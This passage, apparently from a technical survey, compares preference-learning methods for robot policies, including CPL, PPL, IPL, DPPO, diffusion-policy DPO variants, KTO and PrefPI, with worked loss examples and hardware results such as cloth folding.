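Lowering both scores by the same amount now increases the loss, because the preferred segment's score has more weight. With α = 1 and λ = 0.5, the loss is 0.88 for the policy that stays with the recorded actions and 1.43 for the other policy (last column).

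The bias term slightly changes what the policy learns from informative labels. If there are only two actions and people prefer one of them in 75% of comparisons, plain CPL learns to choose it 75% of the time, while setting λ = 0.5 raises this to about 77%. More seriously, reducing the probability of a rejected action still lowers the loss, although the effect is weaker. If a state appears only in rejected segments, training pushes probability away from its recorded action, and the labels don't show which actions should receive that probability instead.

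This makes the starting policy important. Hejna and colleagues first train the policy by behaviour cloning on all the segments, preferred and rejected, so that actions absent from the data start with low probability. Cloning takes 200,000 of the 500,000 training steps when the policy receives the simulator's state, and 80,000 of 200,000 when it receives images. Preference training then shifts the policy towards the better segments. The plain CPL loss has no term that keeps the policy close to the cloned one, although one variant keeps a behaviour-cloning term throughout.

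Pretraining helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Hejna and colleagues suggest that it helps when straying from the recorded actions is especially harmful. But if the policy copies fumbles during pretraining, it must then unlearn them.

### Taking account of who produced each segment

*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) argues that CPL treats all data as if an optimal policy had produced it. The paper's alternative, PPL, records the policy that produced each segment, called the *behaviour policy*. The concern is with datasets from robots or operators with different levels of skill. For example, an expert might open a drawer best by approaching from the right, while a novice does better from the left. Each approach then wins some comparisons, and a learner without a record of who controlled the arm may treat the conflict as random.

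PPL changes the definition of regret. With π_b for the behaviour policy, the two definitions for a single action are:

- **Standard regret:** V*(s) − Q*(s, a)
- **PPL's regret:** V*(s) − Q^b(s, a)

Q* is the expected return if an optimal policy takes over after the action, and Q^b is the expected return if the behaviour policy continues. Suppose a novice lowers the gripper perfectly onto the handle. An expert could get a return of 43 from there, but the novice will probably fumble the pull and get 30. If we ignore the bonus for randomness, the action has a standard regret of 0 and a PPL regret of 13.

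PPL therefore penalizes a good action for mistakes that the operator is likely to make later. Because it sums regret over the segment, it counts the same expected mistake at every step leading up to it. Cho and colleagues present this as the conventional meaning of regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the policy's return. That is a reasonable measure of a policy, but it differs from the measure of individual decisions that Knox and colleagues tested on people.

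Cho and colleagues' criticism of CPL is also open to question. Q* measures how good each action would be if the best decisions followed, so using it doesn't imply that an optimal policy chose the recorded actions. CPL's theorem holds whoever produced the segments. The criticism applies if labellers mark a clip down for the operator's likely future mistakes. Their experiments don't show whether people do this, because an oracle labelled the data using the same method as in the CPL experiments, which follows the standard definition.

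#### The sequential KL term

To turn the new regret into a loss, Cho and colleagues prove that

Q*(s, a) − Q^b(s, a) = αK(s, a)

K(s, a) is the *sequential KL divergence*. It starts with action a, follows the behaviour policy from there, and adds up the discounted KL divergence between the behaviour policy and the optimal policy in each later state. In other words, the return lost by letting the behaviour policy continue depends on how far its choices differ from optimal ones along the way. Combining this with the identity behind CPL gives

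−(PPL's regret) = α log π*(a | s) − αK(s, a)

The log-probability is the score CPL uses, and K is the added term. During training, the policy being learned replaces π*. For a preferred segment, K pulls the learned policy towards the behaviour policy in the states that follow, and for a rejected segment K pushes it away.

Calculating K exactly would require new attempts from every step of every segment. Cho and colleagues instead treat the rest of the recorded segment as a single attempt and look ahead L steps:

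K ≈ (1/L) × sum over the next L steps of log(π_b(a | s) / π(a | s))

With L = 0, they drop the extra term, which leaves CPL.

The behaviour policy's probabilities are fixed numbers in this approximation, so they can change how strongly a pair affects training, but not whether training makes a particular recorded action more or less likely. The paper also gives a version that uses the full KL divergence in each state. That version can pull the policy towards the behaviour policy's average action, which is useful if the recorded action included random noise.

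#### When the behaviour policy is unknown

A robot that collects its own data can save the probability of each action, but old recordings often lack this information. Cho and colleagues then use *pseudo-labels*, which assume that a deterministic policy produced each segment and would always have taken the recorded actions. The term log π_b disappears, and the score for a segment becomes

sum over steps of [log π(aₜ | sₜ) + (1/L) × sum over the next L steps of log π(a | s)]

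This contains the same log-probabilities as CPL but weights them differently. If the look-ahead stops at the end of the segment, the weight rises from 1 for the first action to 2 after L steps. After the early steps, using pseudo-labels is therefore like doubling α in CPL.

Cho and colleagues found that using pseudo-labels instead of the behaviour policy's true probabilities reduced PPL's performance only slightly when the data came from policies with similar success rates. PPL did much better than CPL on those data, which suggests that knowing the behaviour policy accounted for little of its advantage. When they mixed data from policies with 20% and 50% success rates, pseudo-labels did considerably worse than the true probabilities, so knowing the behaviour policy seems more useful for mixed data.

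### Learning a Q-function instead of a reward

CPL and PPL both rely on some form of regret. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, keep the older assumption that people judge by summed reward, but still avoid training a reward network. Their method, IPL, rearranges the Bellman equation:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]

For a fixed policy, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function, so IPL can learn Q and calculate the reward from it. It puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts Q until each segment's summed rewards predict the preference labels. IPL therefore keeps the start and end values that plain DPO omits.

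V must describe good behaviour, but the policy that made the recordings may be poor. IPL therefore alternates between fitting Q to the preferences and updating V with an offline reinforcement learning algorithm such as IQL. It trains the policy by weighted behaviour cloning, as in P-IQL. The V update needs no labels, so it can also use unlabelled recordings.

A constant added to every reward can't be detected from the labels, but it changes Q. With γ = 0.99, adding 1 to each reward adds 100 to Q, and repeated updates can make Q grow without limit. IPL prevents this by penalising the square of the implied reward. On recordings from several people with different levels of skill, removing the penalty reduced the success rate from 87% to 53% at lifting a block and from 58% to 14% at moving a can.

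Hejna and Sadigh prove that IPL reaches the optimal policy for the reward that best balances fitting the labels against the penalty, provided that this reward is unique and the reinforcement learning algorithm converges. When transitions are random, the formula requires the average value of all possible next states, but a recording contains only one. Using the recorded state's value instead leaves luck in the transitions out of the score, as DPO does, even though that luck affects the summed reward.

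IPL performs about as well as training a separate reward network and then running IQL. On four manipulation datasets with human labels, IPL averaged 79.3% success and the reward-network method averaged 79.7%. On five Meta-World tasks with artificial labels, IPL averaged 41% with 500 comparisons and 63% with 4,000, compared with 44% and 60% for the reward-network method. IPL used about 20% fewer parameters, and its results varied less between runs on average. However, its implied reward and policy both change throughout training, which made learning unstable on some datasets.

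### Matching the actions in preferred segments

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) introduces DPPO, which trains a network to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer, without assuming that the preference comes from a sum of rewards or advantages. DPPO then uses the network's predictions to label many more pairs, which is useful when people have compared only 100 to 500 pairs but the dataset is much larger.

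With so few labels, the predictor can give very different predictions for two nearly identical segments. An and colleagues therefore shift a segment by a few steps, a change a person would hardly notice, and train the predictor to give a probability near 0.5 when comparing the original with the shifted version.

The policy's score for a segment is based on distance:

distance = average over steps of the expected distance between the policy's action and the recorded action

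loss = −log σ(λ × distance to rejected segment − distance to preferred segment)

CPL's bias term λ comes from DPPO's loss. Without λ, a policy could move equally far from both segments without increasing the loss. The two losses are also similar in practice, since CPL with a fixed-width policy compares sums of squared distances. They differ mainly in their justification. CPL's score follows from a theory of what labels mean, while DPPO assumes only that a good policy acts more like the preferred segment. If people prefer a segment because the gripper started on the handle, both methods will train the policy to copy whatever the arm did next, but under CPL's theory such a label can at least be recognized as a departure from regret.

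On complex control tasks, DPPO outperformed offline reinforcement learning that used the true reward. Hejna and colleagues also used the predictor to train CPL from 100 or 500 human labels on simulated walking and hopping. On a scale where an expert scores about 100, CPL scored 109 to P-IQL's 89 on one hopping dataset, but only 48 to P-IQL's 72 on one walking dataset. The researchers suspect that the walking labels didn't follow regret, because one person had supplied them using rules planned in advance.

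A program can also learn about movement from unlabelled recordings before it is trained on preferences. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) first learn a compact description of which states different behaviours lead to, without using rewards. They then use comparisons to search for a suitable behaviour and fine-tune it, so the preference labels are not needed for learning how the robot's actions affect the world.

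### Comparing slightly different policies

All of these methods can learn from a fixed dataset. Zhang and Ying instead compare new attempts from two nearly identical policies. Their zeroth-order policy gradient, which they tested in the grid world with random moves, works as follows:

1. Choose a random direction v and change the policy's parameters slightly, from θ to θ + μv.
2. Run both policies to produce several pairs of complete attempts.
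3. Ask several people about each pair, and let p be the share who prefer the changed policy's attempt.
4. Convert p into a difference in reward, using log(p / (1 − p)) for the Bradley-Terry model, and average over the pairs.
5. Move the parameters along v if the average is positive, or in the opposite direction if it is negative. The size of the step depends on the size of the average.

If eight out of ten people prefer the changed policy's attempt, p is 0.8 and the estimated difference is 1.39. If all ten agree, the formula gives infinity, so Zhang and Ying cap p. Each pair also needs several answers for this reason, since a single answer makes p either 0 or 1.

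The method handles random transitions by averaging over attempts, so no single lucky outcome determines the update. The reward doesn't have to be a sum over steps, so people can judge qualities of the whole attempt, such as smoothness. However, the method requires a known formula for converting preference probabilities into reward differences.

Zhang and Ying prove that the method approaches a point where small changes to the policy no longer help, though better policies may exist elsewhere. The error bound includes the term

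d²√(log M) / √M

where d is the number of policy parameters and M is the number of people who judge each pair. For a small network with 14,000 parameters, d² is almost 200 million. The bound therefore offers no useful guarantee for a neural network with a realistic number of labels, although the method may perform better than the bound. A variant changes only some of the parameters at a time, such as one layer, which saves memory but has the same bound. On a physical arm, every update would also require new attempts and new judgements, so the method suits simulation better.

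### Creating comparisons from successes and failures

Some datasets show which attempts succeeded but contain no human comparisons. *Preference-Based Policy Optimization from Sparse-Reward Offline Dataset* (Qiu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) treats successful attempts as preferred over both recorded failures and synthetic behaviour unlike anything in the dataset. Like CPL, the method needs no value function. It is designed for tasks with few rewards, where a value function trained on limited data can greatly overestimate the value of unfamiliar states and actions.

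The synthetic behaviour addresses the problem in the three-action example. One added comparison, in which the first action beats the unrecorded third action, is enough to separate the two policies. With α = 1, it increases the loss by 2.20 for (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and by nothing for (0.5, 0.5, 0). The labels now discourage the third action. Without this comparison, discouraging it depends on the bias term or pretraining.

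Some of these comparisons may be wrong. Gripping a handle a few millimetres to the left may work as well as the recorded grip, and an unrecorded movement may be better. The method also treats success as evidence of good decisions, so it can favour actions that succeeded by luck. Qiu and colleagues report substantially better results than existing methods on difficult offline benchmarks with sparse rewards. These results support the approach for tasks with a clear measure of success, but they don't show how well it captures preferences about *how* a robot succeeds, such as a preference for opening a drawer gently.

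### Requirements of each method

| Method | What it learns | Assumption about labels | Transitions | Data | What it needs besides preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | Policy | They follow standard regret | Can be random | Fixed dataset, ideally with many comparisons per segment | The labeller's discount factor, and a bias term or pretraining to stay near the data |
| PPL | Policy | They follow regret that includes the behaviour policy's future mistakes | Can be random | Fixed or newly collected | The behaviour policy's action probabilities, or pseudo-labels |
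| IPL | Q-function, value function and policy | They follow summed reward | Can be random in theory, but using recorded next states leaves out luck | Fixed or newly collected, with optional unlabelled recordings | A reinforcement learning algorithm and a penalty on large rewards |
| DPPO | Segment predictor and policy | Preferred segments contain actions worth copying | Can be random if labels don't reward luck | A few labelled pairs and many unlabelled recordings | A smoothness term for the predictor and a bias term for the policy |
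| Zeroth-order policy gradient | Policy | They follow a known function of the difference in reward between whole attempts | Can be random | New attempts for every update | Several judgements of each pair |
| Qiu and colleagues | Policy | Successes are better than failures and synthetic behaviour | Luck should be small, because outcomes determine the labels | Fixed dataset with successes and failures | A record of success and a way to generate synthetic behaviour |

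## How are preferences applied to diffusion policies and large robot models?

CPL and DPO both require the log-probability of each recorded action under the policy. A policy that outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions gives this directly. Many newer robot policies don't, because they generate actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. They also tend to output actions in blocks rather than one at a time. Training them on preferences therefore requires a substitute for the log-probability and a rule for distributing one preference label across many blocks.

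### Producing actions by removing noise

A *diffusion policy* starts with a block of random numbers, one for each command it will send to the robot. A network takes the camera images and the noisy block and estimates the noise. The policy removes some of that noise, and repeats this for K steps to produce a usable block of actions. Training is a form of behaviour cloning. The network learns to predict the noise added to recorded blocks of actions, minimising the squared error. *Flow matching* is similar, but its network predicts how the noisy block should move to become a clean one. Both kinds of policy can represent several distinct ways of doing a task, unlike a policy that outputs a single bell curve.

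A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a large pretrained network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. Some VLAs give the probabilities of their actions. OpenVLA, which has seven billion parameters, outputs actions as tokens, as a language model outputs words. In *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026) train OpenVLA to output blocks of eight actions, each made of seven tokens, so the probability of a block is the product of 56 token probabilities. Other VLAs, such as π0.5, use flow matching and don't give action probabilities.

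Action blocks also change what counts as one decision. In the simulated experiments in *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), π0.5 plans ten actions and carries out five before taking a new observation, so a 300-step attempt contains 60 decisions instead of 300. Plain DPO still leaves out the start value, end value and luck. Blocks can also distort the sum of log-ratios. Chen and colleagues' training data consists of overlapping blocks cut from each recording. If a trajectory score added up eight-action blocks starting at every step, it would count most actions eight times.

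### Replacing the log-ratio with a denoising error

Many different denoising sequences can end in the same block of actions. The block's probability is the total over all of them, which is impractical to compute. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) contrasts this with language models, where the log-ratio is easy to calculate. The usual substitute comes from Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues developed for image generators. For a robot, the derivation goes as follows:

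1. **Score the denoising sequence instead of the finished block.** Let aᴷ be the starting noise and a⁰ the finished block. Each step draws aᵏ⁻¹ from a bell curve centred by the network, so its probability is easy to calculate. The score is β times the sum of log(p_θ(aᵏ⁻¹ | aᵏ, s) / p_ref(aᵏ⁻¹ | aᵏ, s)) over all K steps, where p_θ belongs to the trained model and p_ref to the reference model.
2. **Move the average outside the loss.** A recorded block doesn't reveal its denoising sequence, so the score has to be an average over possible sequences. The function −log σ is convex, so the loss of an average is never more than the average of the losses (Jensen's inequality). *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that Diffusion-DPO minimises this upper bound, which lets training use one random noise level at a time.
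3. **Create the noisy blocks artificially.** The program adds noise to the recorded actions instead of running the policy. According to the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), a variant called D3PO uses the model's own denoising sequence.
4. **Replace log-probabilities with squared errors.** As in CPL with a fixed-width bell curve, a squared distance stands in for each log-probability. Here it is the error in predicting the noise.

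Write m_θ for the squared error of the trained model and m_ref for that of the reference model on the same noisy block. The result is

log-ratio ≈ weight × (m_ref − m_θ)

Putting this into the DPO loss, with the weight included in β, gives

loss = −log σ(β(Δ_w + Δ_l))

Δ_w = m_ref − m_θ on the preferred block

Δ_l = m_θ − m_ref on the rejected block

Δ_w is how much training has reduced the denoising error on the preferred actions, and Δ_l is how much it has increased the error on the rejected ones. Suppose the reference model has an error of 0.10 on both blocks, and training lowers the preferred block's error to 0.08 and raises the rejected block's to 0.12. Then Δ_w and Δ_l are both 0.02, and with β = 50 the model gives the observed choice a probability of 0.88.

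Each step of the derivation loses some accuracy. The loss is an upper bound, and the artificially noisy blocks may differ from those the policy passes through when it acts. The method also assumes that a preference between two finished blocks holds at every noise level. The survey describes newer methods that relax this assumption for images. All these approximations concern the probability of a single block, and even an exact log-ratio would not determine how to compare two long attempts.

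### Sharing a label among many decisions

*GRAPE* (2024) was an early attempt to train a VLA on preferences between whole trajectories. It fine-tuned OpenVLA, whose tokens provide the necessary probabilities, and selected the preferred trajectories using a computed cost. It could also repeat the cycle with new attempts. Its trajectory-wise loss adds up the log-ratios before making the comparison:

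loss = −log σ(β × sum of log-ratios in the preferred trajectory − β × sum of log-ratios in the rejected one)

The formula is exact under the conditions for trajectory-level DPO, which are that the attempts start from the same state, run to completion, and take place in an environment without randomness. *GRAPE* compared this approach with a version of DPO that used preferences at each step.

Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, train diffusion policies with a separate comparison at each decision:

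loss = −sum over t of log σ(β × log-ratio at decision t of the preferred trajectory − β × log-ratio at decision t of the rejected one)

The step-wise loss assumes that if one trajectory is better, each of its decisions is likely to be better than the corresponding decision in the other. Suppose two attempts to open a drawer have ten decisions each and differ in quality only at the grasp. With the trajectory-wise loss, a total score difference of 3 gives the preferred attempt a probability of 0.95. With the step-wise loss, reaching 0.95 takes a difference of 3 at every decision, or 30 in total. The step-wise loss therefore keeps pushing the policy to favor the preferred attempt's movements toward the drawer, even though the other attempt's are equally good.

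Vatsa and colleagues avoid the denoising approximation by saving the intermediate blocks when the policy runs, which lets them calculate the probability of each denoising step exactly. But their method needs the policy's own attempts, because a human demonstration has no denoising sequence.

The tests used five simulated tasks that a robot could complete in more than one way, with one way labelled as preferred. On an obstacle-avoidance task, the share of attempts using the preferred route rose from 20% to 88%. When the robot pushed two blocks to targets, the share using the preferred pairing rose from 20% to 68%. The gains were smaller for stacking (26% to 52%) and sorting (23% to 38%).

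*RoDiF* also tries to handle wrong labels. Each comparison casts a soft vote for or against the current policy, and the loss depends on whether roughly a fraction 1 − γ of the votes favor it, so the policy doesn't have to fit every label. With 30% of the labels reversed, the policy still reached 84% on the obstacle task and 66% on the pushing task. However, Vatsa and colleagues chose γ for these two tasks based on how many labels they had reversed, and a robotics team wouldn't know how many of its labels were wrong. They used a fixed value of 0.45 for the other three tasks.

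#### Using human takeovers

Matched attempts are hard to collect on a physical robot because once the gripper has knocked a part over, a person can't restore the exact scene to see what a different action would have done. In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore have a person watch the robot and take over when it gets into trouble. Their method, Action Preference Optimization, marks the ten actions before each takeover as undesirable and all other actions, including the person's corrections, as desirable.

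The loss comes from Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a language-model method that needs good and bad examples but not pairs. With r for the log-ratio of an action, training maximises

λ_D σ(r − z₀) for desirable actions

λ_U σ(z₀ − r) for undesirable actions

The baseline z₀ is the KL divergence between the trained and reference policies, so a desirable action's probability has to rise by more than the policy's typical change. Two neighbouring action tokens may stand for almost the same movement, but their probabilities don't reflect this. Xia and colleagues therefore set the weights λ_D and λ_U by converting the tokens back into movements and measuring the distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. The weight increases with this distance for desirable actions and decreases with it for undesirable ones.

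On a physical arm, Xia and colleagues trained OpenVLA on 100 demonstrations of fitting a square part onto a peg, then collected 20 attempts with takeovers. They also tested changes to the peg's position, the tablecloth and the peg's colour. The table shows success rates, each from 20 trials:

| Training | Original scene | New position | New background | New colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 65% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
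| Cloning of demonstrations and takeover attempts | 65% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Trajectory-wise loss from *GRAPE* | 75% | 40% | 20% | 45% |
| Action Preference Optimization | 85% | 55% | 30% | 55% |

Across the four settings, Action Preference Optimization succeeded in 45 of 80 trials, compared with 36 for the trajectory-wise loss and 25 for the original policy. In four simulated tasks, their average success rates were 48%, 41.5% and 40.5% respectively. KTO without the distance weights reached 43.5%, so the weights seem to account for part of the gain.

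The test is less informative about how well *GRAPE*'s loss works under good conditions. Xia and colleagues chose its positive and negative examples based on when the person took over, so the compared stretches generally began in different states. With π0-FAST, a VLA that encodes blocks of five actions as tokens, this loss reduced the average success rate on two simulated tasks from 66% to 50%, while Action Preference Optimization raised it to 75%.

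Takeovers help locate bad decisions more precisely than comparisons of complete attempts do. But the ten-action window is a guess about when things went wrong, and it covers only half a second at the physical arm's rate of 20 actions per second. If a poor grasp caused a part to slip two seconds later, the method would label the grasp as desirable.

### Folding cloth in a preferred style

Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) ran the largest hardware comparison of these losses in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*. They used two robot arms to fold trousers, sleeves and T-shirts, each in three styles. For each style, they collected 60 demonstrations of that style as preferred examples and 60 of another as rejected examples. They trained the reference model on 100 demonstrations of the third style.

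They compared ordinary imitation, the denoising form of DPO and three variants:

- **Relative Preference Optimization (RPO)** compares each preferred example with every rejected example in the training batch and gives more weight to pairs with similar camera images.
- **KTO** judges each example separately, as in Action Preference Optimization, but uses denoising errors.
- **RKO**, their own method, combines KTO with weights based on image similarity.

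The robots carried out 1,170 attempts in total. The main comparison used ten attempts per method and task, and scored each correct pick and place, with 1 for a complete fold. Averaging the scores over the nine tasks gives:

| Method | Average score | Tasks on which it beat imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of preferred demonstrations | 0.56 | – |
| DPO | 0.55 | 5 of 9 |
| RPO | 0.61 | 7 of 9 |
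| KTO | 0.66 | 8 of 9 |
| RKO | 0.69 | 9 of 9 |

Plain DPO did no better than imitation on average, even though it also used the rejected demonstrations and a reference model trained on the same garment. On one sleeve-folding task, DPO scored 0.35 and imitation scored 0.56. Moletta and colleagues write that the preference methods "consistently outperform" imitation across all tasks, but in their results only RKO does. Scores varied considerably between attempts, so the small differences are weak evidence.

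One likely reason for DPO's poor result is that each label applies to a whole folding style, but the loss compares short blocks of the demonstrations, which may come from different stages of the fold. Another is that rejected demonstrations also contain good actions, such as lowering the gripper to the cloth. RPO's weights favour comparisons between similar scenes, which brings the training closer to the one-step setting. Removing the similarity weights from RKO consistently lowered its scores on the two tasks where Moletta and colleagues tried this.

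The KTO loss as printed would reward larger errors on preferred actions. This is probably a notation mistake, since the method performed well, but the signs in the formulas are worth checking before reimplementing any of these methods.

### Steering without a log-probability

Another solution is to give the policy a description of the behaviour as input and train it by ordinary imitation. Diffusion and flow-matching policies already support this, so there is no need to estimate the probability of an action.

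#### Scores as part of the instruction

In Freeform Preference Learning, by Torne and colleagues, annotators compare attempts on qualities such as speed and carefulness. The method first fits a reward model to these comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula separately for each quality. The model scores each moment of an attempt from the images seen so far, then adds up the scores. The method then writes the attempt's scores into the instruction, as in "fold the shorts, Fast: 1.2, Smooth: 1.2", and trains π0.5 to imitate the recorded actions given that text. At test time, the operator asks for high scores in the instruction.

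Torne and colleagues tested this on a physical arm with between 239 and 325 compared pairs per task. Each success rate comes from 20 attempts:

| Task | Freeform preferences | Single overall preference | Imitation with successful attempts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Placing a cube in a chosen bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Plating toast | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Folding shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
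| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The single-preference method used the same kind of policy and, except for folding shorts, roughly as many labels, so much of the gain seems to come from asking about separate qualities. When plating toast, an attempt could be unhygienic but successful, or use the spatula properly but drop the toast, which made an overall judgement unreliable. The cube task favours separate qualities most, because the target bowl is one of the qualities and a single score can't represent a request for a different bowl.

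Success also depends on how the policy uses the scores. In a simulated task with two objects, Torne and colleagues kept the same reward model but used its scores to weight imitation instead of putting them in the instruction, and success fell from 84% to 18%. In another task, the robot had seen fast demonstrations for the left-hand peg but only slow ones for the right-hand peg. When asked for both speed and the right-hand peg, it finished in about 253 steps on average, faster than any demonstration for that peg.

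#### Exaggerating the preferred behaviour

Rho and colleagues steer a policy towards behaviour that it rarely or never produces. Their method, Preference-Guided Policy Iteration (PrefPI), collects a batch of attempts, and the user picks the best ones. The program trains one version of the policy on the preferred attempts and another on all successful attempts so far. Both versions share the same network, which tells them apart by a marker in the instruction. When the robot acts, the policy combines their predictions:

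guided prediction = ordinary prediction + w × (preferred prediction − ordinary prediction)

With a guidance weight of w = 1, the robot imitates the preferred attempts. Rho and colleagues use w = 5 for π0.5, which exaggerates the difference between the ordinary prediction and the preferred one. As a rough illustration, if the ordinary prediction led to lifting a cube 10 cm and the preferred one to lifting it 11 cm, the robot would aim for about 15 cm. The next batch of attempts then contains higher lifts to choose from, so repeated rounds can move the robot far from its original behaviour.

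Rho and colleagues trained π0.5 on 100 demonstrations of placing a cube on a plate with a physical arm, then tried three preferences:

- **Higher lifts:** the maximum height rose from 10.7 cm to 19.8 cm after three rounds of 50 attempts. Three more rounds brought it only to 20.4 cm.
- **Speed:** the time per attempt fell from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds after five rounds of 30 attempts.
- **Longer throws:** the distance increased about 4.5 times, with 30 attempts per round.

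Success stayed above 90% in most rounds. The changes are large for so few attempts, but each preference concerns one measurable quantity. A person who wanted the robot to be "careful" might choose less consistently.

In simulation, Rho and colleagues compared PrefPI with DPO and other methods on diffusion policies, using equal numbers of labels. DPO changed the behaviour in the desired direction, but always less than PrefPI did. A method that first learned a reward did better than PrefPI at making the arm take a detour on its way to an object. PrefPI's success rate fell to roughly 30% on that task, where the initial policy's behaviour had almost no variety. In a separate test, they trained one starting policy on demonstrations with a wide range of lifting heights and another on demonstrations with a narrow range. The more varied policy reached about 24 cm with over 85% success, while the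 other reached 20 cm with about 50%.

### Which methods account for multiple steps?

A method can use a denoising error correctly and still treat a robot task as a single choice. These are the cases for applying each method to a chain of decisions:

| Method | What it compares | Case for using it over many steps | Physical-robot tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GRAPE* | Whole trajectories | Exact if they share a start, finish the task and involve no luck | Yes, plus 20 trials per setting by Xia and colleagues |
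| Action Preference Optimization | Single actions against a baseline | No derivation, but takeovers give some information about individual decisions | 20 trials per setting |
| *RoDiF* | Decisions at the same time step | Derived for one state, then extended by assuming every decision in the better trajectory is better | None |
| RKO for cloth | Blocks from two folding styles | Relies on a convergence result for one-step choices | 10 attempts per task and method |
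| Freeform Preference Learning | Whole trajectories on each quality | Learns a trajectory reward, but credits actions with lucky outcomes | 20 attempts per task and method |
| PrefPI | Preferred attempts with all successes | Derived for whole trajectories, but applies guidance to each block | 30 or 50 attempts per round |

*RoDiF* comes closest to a multi-step derivation of a DPO loss. To compare two blocks in the same state, Vatsa and colleagues replace rewards with optimal Q-values, which makes the choice a true one-step problem. When they compare two trajectories, however, the states differ after the first decision, so the unknown constants no longer cancel. Treating the log-ratios as advantages, as in CPL, would solve this, but it wouldn't justify assuming that every decision in the preferred trajectory was better.

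Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Maximize Your Diffusion*, apply the denoising form of DPO to control tasks. They can rank either planned trajectories by return or individual actions by Q-value. Ranking actions from the same state by Q-value accounts for later consequences. However, they must first learn the Q-function with IQL, so using DPO no longer avoids this extra training stage.

PrefPI and Freeform Preference Learning can reinforce actions that succeeded by luck, just as reweighting whole trajectories by their return does. This matters little when the arm is carrying a cube it already holds, but could matter more for insertion or handling a slippery object.

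A one-step loss is appropriate when the label concerns only a single block of actions. VISTA, a method from Chen and colleagues, draws the future paths of points in the scene onto a camera image, then trains OpenVLA to prefer the recorded block of actions to a block from another image in the batch. Both blocks are treated as responses to the same image, and whether a block follows the drawn paths doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. A final stage transfers what the model has learned to images without drawn paths. VISTA raised average success on four sets of simulated tasks from 76.3% to 79.4%. It teaches the model to pay attention to the image, but not which way of doing a task people prefer.

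### When preferred actions become less likely too

DPO's loss falls as the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected actions widens, even if both actions become less likely. Suppose training changes the log-ratio of the preferred action from 0 to −1 and that of the rejected action from 0 to −4. With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05. But the preferred action has 37% of its original probability, and the probability lost by both actions has gone to actions nobody compared. Razin and colleagues call this *likelihood displacement*. CPL has a similar weakness, as the example with three actions showed.

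The same thing can happen with denoising errors. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025), which proposes a safeguard for image generators, distinguishes widening the margin between two samples from preserving the preferred one. Suppose the errors start at 0.10 and rise to 0.12 on the preferred block and 0.18 on the rejected one. Then Δ_w is −0.02 and Δ_l is 0.08. Their sum is positive, so the loss falls even though the model has become worse at producing the preferred actions. A robot may then make a movement that resembles neither block.

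Rho and colleagues met this problem when they trained their DPO baseline over several rounds. The loss could improve by increasing the error on rejected actions, and training became unstable. They therefore limited how much the rejected block could contribute:

loss = −log σ(β(Δ_w + min(Δ_l, κ))) + penalty when Δ_l exceeds κ

With their cap of κ = 0.02, the example above gives −0.02 + 0.02 = 0, so the preference term no longer improves, and the penalty makes the total loss worse. Further improvement has to come from denoising the preferred block better. They also updated the reference policy every round and limited the size of the gradients. Training became much more stable, but they introduced these changes together, so the effect of the cap alone is unclear.

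*FlowPRO* (2026) addresses the problem in VLAs that use flow matching. It starts from DPO's one-step relation, with a robot state in place of the prompt, and learns from actions that people collect by remote control. It then adapts a method called PRO, which splits the DPO loss into a part that separates preferred from rejected actions and a regulariser based on an imaginary "hyper-response" that stands for all unobserved actions. In the three-action example, this would bring the unrecorded third action into the loss, so the loss would account for any probability that shifted to it. According to Rho and colleagues, *FlowPRO* also repeats data collection and fine-tuning in the real world, which can help because new attempts reveal actions that were missing from the first dataset.

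KTO offers some protection against preferred actions becoming less likely, because each one has its own loss term that increases when this happens. This may be one reason KTO did better than DPO at folding cloth. Another possible reason is that KTO avoids pairing unrelated blocks.

Leaving out the rejected actions avoids the problem. Rho and colleagues included a baseline that only imitated the preferred attempts in each round. On three simulated tasks where the starting policy already succeeded about half the time, this baseline and PrefPI performed best overall, with imitation slightly ahead on two. But when the robot had to go well beyond its existing behaviour, imitation changed that behaviour very little. A team that needs DPO's contrast between preferred and rejected actions can record Δ_w and Δ_l separately during training. If the loss falls while Δ_w is negative, the policy is moving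 away from the behaviour that people preferred.

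## Why do results for the same method disagree?

CPL beats P-IQL on Meta-World in the paper that introduced it, but loses clearly in the PPL paper and narrowly in the PAWS paper. The three papers share a simulator and five tasks, but they use different recordings, labels and numbers of comparisons. A rerun on the original data came close to CPL's original scores, so a mistake in the first paper is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The effect of having few comparisons is fairly clear. The much larger gap between the CPL and PPL papers is still partly unexplained, because several conditions changed at once.

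### How the three experiments differ

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks: picking an object out of a bin, pressing a button, opening a door, opening a drawer, sliding a plate and sweeping an object into a hole. For each task, they recorded 2,500 attempts of 250 steps by a partly trained policy. These policies succeeded roughly half the time, though the actual rates ranged from 16% for the button to 60% for the drawer. The researchers added random noise to the actions, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1.

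Hejna and colleagues cut 64-step segments from these recordings and built two kinds of dataset. The *dense* one has 2,500 segments and a label for every possible pair. The *sparse* one has 20,000 segments and uses each once, which gives 10,000 labels. Policies learned either from the simulator's state or from small camera images. They also modified the simulator to vary the goal and the arm's starting position between attempts, and gave the policy access to the goal, which Meta-World hides by default.

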